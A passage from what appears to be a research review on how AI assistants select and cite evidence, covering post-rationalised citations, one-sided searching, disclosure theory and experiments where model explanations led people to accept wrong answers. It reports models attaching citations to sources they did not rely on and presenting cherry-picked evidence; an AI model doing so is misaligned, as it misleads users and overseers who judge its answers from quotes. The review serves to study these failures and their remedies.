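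This comparison varied whether the earlier answer appeared in the conversation, but not what the model had learned in training. Whatever led the model to the wrong answer was also present in the runs without that answer, and it could have affected the queries there too. Together, this comparison and the number game suggest that models often test their own guesses in a one-sided way, but that the harm to their answers varies a great deal between models and can be close to zero.

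### Citations attached afterwards

Some systems produce post-rationalised citations by design. They write the whole answer, then search for documents to attach to it. Others retrieve documents first and write the answer and citations together, which at least makes it possible for the answer to come from the documents.

Because a citation doesn't show where the answer came from, Wallat and colleagues devised a planting test. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them. The researchers then paste a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase, and ask the question again. The pasted words add no information, so a model that had relied on the content of its original source would have no reason to cite the altered passage. If the citation moves there, the model was probably matching words.

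Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers. Among answers in which the original phrase reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document, 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The study did not measure how often the model would have cited those passages without the pasted words.

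Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control and repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran each question with and without the pasted words and subtracted one citation rate from the other:

rate caused by planting = P(cites the passage | words pasted) − P(cites the passage | words not pasted)

How much the control matters depends on the passage. If the model retrieved a passage but did not cite it, removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The researchers set the model to give the same output every time for the same prompt, so the control rate is zero. When they swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, the four models they tested cited it without planting in only 17 of 7,625 cases. But for passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, the figure without a control is misleading.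 If any citation of the passage counts, the model cited it 79% to 90% of the time after planting, which looks like frequent post-rationalisation. Without planting the rate was 100%, because the researchers had picked those passages for being cited.

Their main test altered passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. Qwen moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. In one example, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that sentence into the plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

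The control was zero for this kind of passage, so it can't explain why these rates are so much lower than 57%. The two studies used different models, chose the pasted words differently and counted different sets of answers, and nobody has tested which difference matters. The test also doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. After planting, the passage does contain the words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it to follow that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and did not check individual cases by hand.

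The study also tested whether training a model to give correct answers makes its citations more faithful. Developers had built three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Search-R1 and ReSearch post-rationalised at about the same rate as the original model on all four datasets. R-Search was 3.0 points worse on the web-page questions and showed no detectable difference on the others. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. Every model received the same five passages, so the test does not cover what the agents do when they search for themselves.

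The result makes sense because the reward did not depend on whether a citation matched the source of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan suggest running the planting test during training and penalising a model when its citation follows the pasted words, but they have not tried it. Nakano and colleagues warned of a different danger, that rewarding WebGPT for raters' approval could encourage it to cherry-pick references.

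A post-rationalised citation can still be accurate and useful to a judge, and it may even be stronger evidence than a faithful one. An answer copied from an encyclopedia gives the judge one source, but an answer that the assistant remembered and then found in the encyclopedia may give two, provided the assistant didn't learn the fact from that encyclopedia or its copies. The citation's value also depends on how hard the assistant had to look for a supporting source, and whether it passed over others that did not support its answer. Wallat and colleagues also describe a citation that gives the judge no evidence, in which a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document about the city's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

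### What reduces one-sided searching

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to look for evidence against its own answer. Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of their models, always with the wrong guess present. The first was to search explicitly for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with giving the model the same wrong guess and no instruction.

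| Model | Search for evidence against the hypothesis | Read a source for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling models to search for opposing evidence repaired almost all of the damage for Sol and helped three other models a lot. Telling them to read a source for each candidate answer helped less, perhaps because a model can't do this for a candidate its search never found. GLM-5 improved by 30 points even though it opened counter-evidence about as often as before, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents. The share of runs in which MiniMax opened counter-evidence rose by 7 points, but its accuracy fell, which a developer would miss by measuring only how often a model reads opposing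 sources. The researchers call these tests exploratory. They did not try the instructions on questions without a wrong guess, where searching for objections might make a model doubt correct answers.

Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two methods that psychologists had used to help people with the number game. In one, the player picks a property of the last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property. In the other, the player looks for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, so that a "no" is informative about the second rule. For the six set-ups with a reasoning stage, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. For the five without one, on average, looking for opposites helped slightly, while looking for two rules made results worse. The success rate of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 33% to 10% with the two-rule method.

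Training can build in some of this habit. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own outputs from games in which it had received the "opposites" instruction. Without that instruction, the fine-tuned model did better than the original at the number game and at a different puzzle about which objects switch on a machine, though on the second puzzle the instruction worked better than the training. When it could retry competition mathematics problems after learning that its answer was wrong, the fine-tuned model eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the original. The gains for the larger Qwen3-32B were small and not statistically significant. None of these tasks involved finding or quoting documents, so it is not yet known whether the training would produce more balanced citations.

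Giving a model more search results seems to help little. Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results per search from five to 20 while the model could see its own wrong answer. The searches found more of the pages containing the correct answer, but accuracy rose by only half a point, give or take about five points. Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage. But somebody has to find the decisive passage first, and in 19 of 51 runs where Nemotron was given it, the model kept searching until it hit its limit and then gave no answer.

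Another approach is to leave the search as it is and correct for its bias afterwards. Xiao and colleagues estimate what all the available documents would show on average, based on the ones the agent read and how likely it was to pick each one. The ten supplement trials illustrate the core of the method. Each trial scores 1 if it found a benefit and 0 if it didn't, so the true average is 0.3. If the assistant picks one of the three favourable trials 80% of the time, the trials it reads will average 0.8. Each favourable trial then has a 26.7% chance of being picked, compared with 10% if all ten were equally likely, so the method gives it a weight of 10/26.7, or 0.375. The weighted average over many searches is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, which matches the true average.

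The full method also predicts a score for every document in advance and adjusts for searches that stop early. For the public research agent, its average error was 0.23 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.57 for simply averaging the scores of the documents the agent had read. The advance predictions alone, which ignored everything the agent read, had an error of 0.24. The full method improved more on these predictions for medical reviews, where it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.16. It needs a complete list of the available documents and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each one. A developer running a search over a fixed collection could keep such records, but a person reading an assistant's answer does not have them.

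## What selected evidence can and cannot show the reader

A judge usually sees the quotes under an answer but not the search that produced them. In the cold-supplement example, the judge sees two accurate sentences from two trials, both reporting shorter colds. How much those sentences should persuade the judge depends on how the assistant chose them.

Suppose that 70% of trials come out positive if the supplement works and 30% come out positive if it doesn't. The judge knows nothing about the supplement except these rates and starts by giving it a 50% chance of working.

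If the two trials are a random draw, the chance that both are positive is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the supplement works and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.49 / 0.09, or about 5.4. Multiplying even starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 5.4 to 1 that the supplement works, which is a probability of 5.4 / 6.4, or about 84%.

Now suppose the assistant can look through all ten trials and quotes two positive ones whenever there are two to quote. It fails only if the ten include no positive trial or exactly one, so the chance that it succeeds is:

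- if the supplement works, 1 − 0.3¹⁰ − 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ = 0.9999
- if it doesn't, 1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ = 1 − 0.028 − 0.121 = 0.851

The ratio is 0.9999 / 0.851, or about 1.18, and the even guess moves only to 1.18 / 2.18, or about 54%. The quotes could be the same two sentences in both cases. The same calculation for other numbers of trials shows how quickly their value falls:

| Trials to choose from | Chance of two positive quotes if it works | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Even guess becomes |
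|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 9% | 5.4 | 84% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 3.6 | 78% |
| 5 | 97% | 47% | 2.1 | 67% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 85% | 1.18 | 54% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

The relevant number is how many trials the whole process could have drawn on. If the assistant's query returns only favourable reports, the assistant may have read just two trials, but the search engine selected them from all ten.

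With ten trials, the assistant could probably have defended the opposite answer too. Whether or not the supplement works, the ten have an 85% chance of including at least two positive and two negative trials. A judge who isn't sure how the assistant chose its quotes should also be cautious. If the quotes are equally likely to be a random draw or the best two of ten, the ratio is about 1.6 and the judge's guess moves to 61%.

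In the example, the full record has three positive trials and seven negative ones. Because there are four more negative trials than positive ones, the likelihood ratio is (0.3 / 0.7)⁴, or 0.034, which lowers the even starting guess to about 3%. A judge who takes the quotes at face value ends up at 84%, and one who allows for selection ends up at 54%. The second judge has drawn the right conclusion from the quotes but is still far from the 3% that the full record supports.

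### When a sceptical reader can force disclosure

A judge who suspects selection can also learn from what is missing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled this with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. The salesman may conceal any of the data and be as vague as he likes, but he can't say anything false. Milgrom proved that if the buyer reacts sensibly to every report, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase.

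If a product has a single test score, buyers will judge a salesman who doesn't show it by the average score of those who stay silent. Any salesman who scores above that average does better by showing his score. This lowers the average for the rest, and the process repeats until only the worst scores remain hidden. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom gives a shorter proof. The salesman can always show the exact data, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the data would. No product is therefore underrated. Since the buyer's opinions are right on average, no product can be overrated either.

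The result depends on demanding conditions. Reporting must cost nothing, and the buyer must be able to tell when something is missing. In Milgrom's words, the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." The seller must also be able to respond to suspicion. An assistant whose searches never returned the seven unfavourable trials can't show them to a doubtful judge, though the judge could ask it to search again.

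Milgrom suggested studying sellers whose amount of data the buyer can't verify. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) summarises later work. Dye in 1985, and Jung and Kwon in 1988, considered a seller who may or may not have a piece of evidence. Sellers with poor evidence can then stay silent and pass for sellers who have none. For example, suppose scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely and half the products have a score. In equilibrium, every seller with a score below about 41 hides it, and buyers value a silent seller's product at about 41, the average across untested products and products with hidden scores. If 90% of products have a score, the cut-off falls to about 24. It reaches zero only when buyers know that every product has a score.

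Gao studies sellers with large datasets, who can omit just enough bad results to make the rest look like a complete record from a better product. Suppose 100 trials of the supplement exist, 30 of them positive. An assistant that left out 57 of the 70 negative trials would show 30 positive and 13 negative, about the 70% success rate expected of a supplement that works. A judge might find this more convincing than a list with no failures. The only sign of the omission is that the record has 43 trials instead of 100, so a judge who knows how many there should be would not be fooled. In Gao's model, honest senders with small, favourable datasets are also worse off, because readers can't tell them from senders who have trimmed a large one.

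Limited space is another obstacle. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of these. This scepticism protects the buyer from being fooled but doesn't reveal the rest of the data. Similarly, a sceptical reader of the two quotes under the assistant's answer still can't tell what the rest of the evidence shows.

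Selected results can still be more informative than random ones. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger set with the same number of random results. Which are more informative depends on the shape of the data's distribution, and with normally distributed errors the selected results are. Suppose each trial estimates how many days the supplement takes off a cold, with a normal error whose standard deviation is one day. The best of ten estimates will be 1.54 days too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59 days. A judge who knows that it is the best of ten can subtract 1.54 days and get a more precise figure than one random trial would give, but a judge who doesn't know will overestimate the effect by about a day and a half on average.

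The two quotes lose their value because they report only whether colds were shorter, and almost any set of ten trials includes two that found shorter colds. Quotes that give the size of the effect are more likely to remain informative after selection. If the best of ten trials shortened colds by only an hour, the supplement probably does very little.

### Whether readers correct for selection

People make some allowance for selection, but usually not enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Unravelling should have led senders to reveal unfavourable information too, but they disclosed the favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing.

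The shortfall varies between people. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information they saw and treated its average as the average of all the information. An earlier version, Enke (2017), reported that some participants corrected fully while many others completely neglected the missing information. An average can hide this split. If half the judges of the supplement moved to 84% and half to 54%, the average of 69% would look like a mild error shared by everyone.

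The most detailed test is Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. They had 414 students play a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball in the urn carried a letter, which was A on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow one. A sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, then chose which of those balls to show a receiver, who estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, and receivers when it was accurate. Senders could show at most one ball or at most three, and had between one and 50 to choose from.

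Senders could show up to three balls. The correlation between the urn's colour and the receivers' estimates was 0.59 when senders had only three balls to choose from, 0.62 when they had ten, and 0.15 when they had 50. Senders with ten or 50 balls hardly ever left a slot empty, so requiring them to fill every slot would have changed almost nothing.

Receivers discounted selected evidence, but not enough. On seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when the sender had only that ball, and at 64% when the sender had chosen it from 50. A yellow urn will produce at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time, so if every sender had shown their best ball, the right estimate would have been about 50%. Some senders did not show their best ball, which made the A weak evidence for a red urn. Even allowing for this, receivers' estimates were 10 to 12 points too high in three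 of the four conditions with selection, and about 5 points too high in the fourth.

The senders who held back showed good balls when the urn was red but avoided showing them when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. They made up 17% of senders in the condition with three balls out of 50. Their evidence was far more informative than the majority's (a correlation of 0.90 against 0.48, for an ideal receiver). So a selector's scruples can make selected evidence much more informative, but the receivers could not tell which kind of sender they were facing.

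These receivers had an easier task than someone reading an assistant's answer. They knew the sender's motive and how many balls there were, and after each round they saw every ball the sender had held. None of these experiments involved AI, but a judge who lacks all three advantages seems unlikely to do better. Letting senders disclose more may not make readers more careful either. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected readers to be suspicious of gaps, but readers did not become more suspicious.

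### People shown one side's evidence

An early machine-learning experiment closely resembled the supplement example. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used two sets of multiple-choice reading tests written for Chinese students of English. RACE has written passages and four answer options per question, and DREAM has dialogues and three options. The researchers assigned each option, right or wrong, a program called an agent to pick the sentence from the passage that would most increase another model's confidence in that option. Some agents tried every sentence on the other model, while others learned to predict the effect.

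People then saw the question, the options and one chosen sentence, without the passage. The researchers used 100 questions from each test and collected five human answers for each option. The table shows how often people chose the option the sentence was meant to support. The learned agent is the one that did best overall on RACE.

| How people got the sentence | RACE, option right | RACE, option wrong | DREAM, option right | DREAM, option wrong |
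|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| Word matching with the question and option | 69.6% | 21.5% | 68.8% | 28.1% |
| Learned agent | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |

The sentences the learned agent selected drew people towards its option whether or not that option was right, and on RACE they roughly doubled how often people chose a wrong one. Sentences selected by people had much the same effect, so the risk comes from choosing evidence for one side, whether a person or a machine does it. The effect was larger for right options than for wrong ones, presumably because the passage supported them better.

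The sentence helped overall if it raised the ratio of how often people chose a right option to how often they chose a wrong one. On RACE, this ratio was 3.3 without a sentence and fell to 2.4 with the learned agent's sentences, so people's choice became a weaker sign that the option was right. On DREAM, where people had more trouble guessing, the ratio rose from 1.5 to 2.1. With sentences from word matching, it was 3.2 on RACE and 2.4 on DREAM, better than with the learned agent's sentences on both.

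This is one of the few experiments to vary who selected the evidence while keeping its form fixed at one sentence from the same passage. But the researchers told each selector which option to support, and even the word-matching method had the option in its query. The comparison shows how one-sided selection affects readers, but not whether a model that has made a mistake will carry it into its choice of evidence, since none of the selectors had an answer of its own.

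### Supported by the quote, but not true

A quote can fully support an answer that is false. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions from Google results and gave a quote with each answer. The system could make each quote match the source page exactly, so a judge didn't need to check whether the quote was real.

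Raters judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quote *supported* it. For the second judgment, the instructions said, "The evidence must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." Raters were also supposed to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false. GopherCite's best versions passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which it scored lowest, it passed on about 90% and 80% of the rest.

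The researchers then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, such as popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported. When raters checked the same answers against lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.4% true, so at least 36.9% were plausible and supported but not true. The original Gopher model, answering without quotes, was truthful 31.0% of the time, although it gave uninformative answers more often.

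Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said firemen burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggested that they knew such answers weren't literally true, so part of the gap reflects how the raters read the instructions. TruthfulQA was also designed to draw false answers from models, so the gap is probably much smaller on ordinary questions.

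The rest of the gap is harder to fix with better instructions, because there may be no passage to quote in support of the true answer. Menick and colleagues note that if no web page says that Red Bull can't give you wings, a system that must support its answer with a quote will struggle to say so. Their system did better on the question of how much of the brain people use, because there are articles that debunk the 10% myth. Negative claims are also hard to support with a quote. No single sentence is likely to show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, though a list of their occupations would.

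The supplement answer would easily pass GopherCite's tests. It is a reasonable reply, its quotations are verbatim, and a judge who has seen only those sentences could well find them convincing. Menick and colleagues described nearly the same case as a limitation of their method, noting that citing one study can seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

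### What restores the value of the evidence

A judge can open the whole source to check whether a quote represents it fairly. On RACE, people who read the full passage answered 82.3% of questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for people who had only the question. But a full trial report doesn't cover trials its authors didn't know of, so someone judging the supplement would learn little more from reading both quoted reports in full than from the quotes. They would need the other eight trials, which few people will read.

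A count could replace most of that reading. "Three of ten similar trials found a benefit" is shorter than either quote and, under the assumptions above, is all the judge needs to reach 3%. Farina and colleagues compare such summaries to nutrition labels, and note that they lose detail and that someone has to verify them. If the assistant does the counting, an error in its search can affect the count as easily as it affected the quotes.

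Knowing that ten trials exist protects the judge from being misled by two quotes, but to learn more the judge needs more quotes. If the assistant has to show its best five and all five are positive, the likelihood ratio is about 6.3 and the guess moves to 86%. In the example, the assistant has only three positive trials, so it would have to include two negative ones. The judge could then infer that the other five were negative too, and would arrive at 3% after reading half the trials. This works only if the number of quotes keeps pace with the number of sources. When Farina and colleagues' senders had ten balls, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. When they had 50, showing three instead of one made no detectable difference. On the open web, where a popular claim may have hundreds of supporting pages, five quotes would do little.

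Even two quotes can be informative if a fixed rule determines which trials the assistant quotes. If it always had to quote the two largest trials, and size were unrelated to the result, the ratio would return to 5.4. With three positive trials out of ten, both quotes would be favourable only one time in 15.

A weaker rule can also work. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who must disclose data continuously from the start but can choose where to stop. Suppose the assistant must quote the ten trials in order of publication, without skipping any, and chooses to stop as soon as positive trials outnumber negative ones by two. It will reach that point 91% of the time if the supplement works and 17% of the time if it doesn't, again a ratio of 5.4. To rely on this, the judge would need to know the order of publication and be able to check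 that no trial was missing.

An opponent who picks evidence for the other side also stops the judge from being misled, but may add no information. In the 85% of cases where ten trials include at least two of each kind, each side can show two quotes, and the likelihood ratio of those four quotes is exactly 1. The judge learns more if each side can show everything it finds, because one side would then have three trials and the other seven.

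Perez and colleagues tested a version of this by showing people the sentences that agents had chosen for all the options together. On average, people read about three of the 18 sentences in a RACE passage and got between 65.7% and 73.2% of the questions right, depending on which of eight kinds of agent had chosen the sentences. When two simple word-matching methods chose the sentences using only the question, and so favoured no option, people got 69.2% and 69.7% right. On DREAM, people got between 70.0% and 83.8% right with the agents' sentences, and 77.5% and 79.1% with the word-matching methods. Competition between agents removed the one-sidedness, but it had no clear advantage over methods that favoured no option.

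Letting each side challenge the other's selection of evidence can lead to worse decisions. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a court in which two opposed parties select their evidence and a cross-examiner can try to persuade the court that the other party has withheld something. Without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination reduced the quality of the court's decisions.

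## Experiments comparing a model's explanations with retrieved passages

Perez and colleagues showed that one-sided evidence sways readers, but they told each selector which side to take. Someone checking an AI answer is more likely to see the system's own explanation or passages from a search tool. Several experiments have given these aids to different groups and compared how often each group accepted wrong answers.

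Si, Goyal and colleagues (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023) made an early comparison of model explanations with retrieved passages, using claims about facts in Wikipedia. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources, separately and together. Irons and colleagues, Warren and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues also varied the type of aid.

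The percentages in the table can be compared only within a study, because the questions differed in difficulty and "accepted" means different things across studies. In Kim and Irons, it means people agreed with a wrong answer on the screen. Warren's participants could either use the AI's prediction or do more research, so the figure is how often they used a wrong prediction. Si and Jain had people check claims or sentences that an AI checker had also checked. Their figures are how often people reached the wrong verdict on the items the checker got wrong, whether or not they saw its verdict.

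| Study | Who wrote the answer | Who made the aid | Form of the aid | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si | A person wrote the claim, GPT-3.5 the verdict | Nobody | None | 51% |
| Si | Same | Retriever | Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 46% |
| Si | Same | GPT-3.5 | Explanation with verdict | 65% |
| Si | Same | Retriever and GPT-3.5 | Paragraphs and explanation | 57% |
| Si | Same | GPT-3.5 | Arguments for both sides | 44% |
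| Kim | GPT-4o, told which answer to give | Nobody | None | 78% |
| Kim | Same | Perplexity, running GPT-4o | Three links | 68% |
| Kim | Same | GPT-4o | Explanation | 83% |
| Kim | Same | Perplexity and GPT-4o | Links and explanation | 77% |
| Irons | GPT-OSS 20B, asked for wrong answers | The article's authors | Full article | 26% |
| Irons | Same | Keyword retriever, with the answer in its query | Three paragraphs | 19% |
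| Irons | Same | GPT-OSS 20B, told to justify the answer | Explanation | 60% |
| Warren | Qwen2.5-14B | Existing fact-checking dataset | Two documents | 36% |
| Warren | Same | Dataset and Qwen2.5-14B | Documents and explanation of the verdict | 39% |
| Warren | Same | Dataset and Qwen2.5-14B | Documents and explanation of the model's uncertainty | 32% |
| Jain | Gemini wrote the sentence, a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro the verdict | Nobody | None | 39% |
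| Jain | Same | Fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro | Searches and quotes | 36% |
| Jain | Same | Fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro | Searches, quotes, reasoning and verdict | About 55% |

### The same passages, in full or summarised

Si and colleagues used a collection of claims that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. Eighty participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. For every claim, a retriever found ten Wikipedia paragraphs averaging 188 words. One group read these paragraphs. Another group read a short paragraph that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote from the same ten, explaining whether the claim was true and why.

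People with no help judged 59% of the claims correctly, compared with 73% for those who had the paragraphs and 74% for those who had the explanation. People with the explanation took about one minute per claim, while those with the paragraphs took about two and a half. Accuracy depended heavily on whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right. On the 78% of claims where it was right, the explanation group scored 87% and the paragraph group 79%. On the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, the explanation group scored 35%, worse than the paragraph group (54%) and people with no help (49%). Many participants said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

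Which aid is better overall therefore depends on how often the explainer is right. If people kept behaving as they did here, explanations would lead to more correct judgments than passages whenever the explainer was right more than about 70% of the time. Models stronger than GPT-3.5 easily exceed 70% on questions like these, so comparing people's average accuracy with each aid would favour explanations even more today, but it would not show whether people had become better at noticing the model's remaining mistakes.

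People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (41%). For example, GPT-3.5 called a claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts that matched the claim.

The researchers also tried a two-sided version, in which GPT-3.5 wrote one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. Weighted by how often each case occurred, overall accuracy was about 69%, lower than with the one-sided explanation or the passages. People mostly judged by which side seemed stronger, which fails when the model invents a fact. For example, Joe Torre ranked fifth among baseball managers by number of wins, but GPT-3.5 ranked him third in the paragraph supporting a false claim about him.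 Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati later found in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that two-sided explanations were the only kind that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Explanations for answers that were wrong on purpose

Irons and colleagues used GPT-OSS 20B to write both the answers and the explanations. Their material came from three articles about threatened animals in *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. The model extracted five facts from each article, such as the study's location and main finding. The 162 participants formed three groups of 54, and each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest, and the third saw only GPT-OSS's explanation.

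People accepted 86.5% of the answers when they had explanations, 64.7% when they had retrieved paragraphs and 71.5% when they had the full article. Overall accuracy differed much less, at 80.8%, 83.1% and 85.7%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers plotted how well each group did on the wrong answers alone without printing the percentages, but the other two averages determine them. Let R be the share of right answers that people accepted and W the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Then

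acceptance = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × W

accuracy = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × (1 − W)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives W = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%.

| Aid | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 11% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 9% |
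| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 21% |

The explanation group accepted nearly every right answer and most of the wrong ones. The paragraph group caught the most errors but also rejected about one right answer in six. Which result is worse depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose it gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the experiment. With explanations, they would let through three of the five errors and reject two right answers. With paragraphs, they would let through one error but reject 15 right answers. A company that wants quick approvals might prefer the explanations, while a researcher building a medical dataset would probably prefer the paragraphs, even if that meant rechecking 15 good answers. People may also become less watchful when errors are rare, so the results could be worse with both aids.

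The explanations mainly hurt accuracy on the harder answers, which were lists or summaries. On these, the explanation group accepted far more answers than the other two groups and was significantly less accurate than the group with the full article. The three groups were about equally accurate when the answer was a single fact, such as a location. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and call it exploratory.

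Participants who saw explanations also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the paragraph group and 4.1 in the full-article group. All three groups trusted their aid about equally. Participants were told that "a different AI" would check each answer, so they may have treated an explanation that agreed with the answer as a second opinion, which would raise their trust in the answering AI. Irons and colleagues suggest instead that people who had accepted more answers concluded that the system must be accurate.

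Agreement between AI systems can mislead people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. Teams that started with the right answer gave it up 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Nobody has repeated the experiment by Irons and colleagues with an accurate label, so it is unclear how much of the 60% is due to the promise of a separate checker.

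Other features of the design limit what the 60% can show about a model that explains its own mistakes. GPT-OSS got all 15 answers right, so the researchers asked it for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited these to match the right ones in style. The wrong answers were not mistakes the model had made on its own, and it had the article when it wrote the explanations. A model that had misread the article might misread it again when explaining its answer, and its explanation could be more coherent and its error harder to spot.

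The prompt for the explanations gave GPT-OSS the answer and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", without asking whether the answer was right. The model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations in the experiment. If they had asked it neutrally to check each answer against the article, it would probably have caught many more errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people respond to a fluent case for a wrong answer, but weaker evidence of how often a model would make that case without being asked.

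The retriever's query also contained the answer, but the retriever searched only an article that contradicted the wrong answer, while GPT-OSS could write whatever fitted the wrong answer. This may partly explain why the paragraph group caught so many errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject an answer when the paragraphs weren't enough to confirm it, which would also explain why they rejected some correct answers.

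The researchers excluded responses from people who did not open the aid, so these figures describe only judges who opened it. Unlike the paragraphs, the explanation was newly written, argued for a conclusion, and came from a language model. Irons and colleagues did not test paragraphs picked by GPT-OSS or explanations from another model, so they can't tell which of these differences mattered.

### Adding an explanation to the evidence

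Many AI products show an explanation together with links to sources. Kim and colleagues tested this combination with 308 people, who answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. This selection is why people who saw only Theta's answer accepted wrong answers more often (78%) than right ones (67%).

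An explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 78%, and of wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Links raised acceptance of right answers to 73% but lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 68%, so they were the better aid for telling the two apart. Most people (189 of the 308) clicked no links. When Theta gave a wrong answer with links, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't, compared with about 20% when there were no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so clicking may not explain all of the difference.

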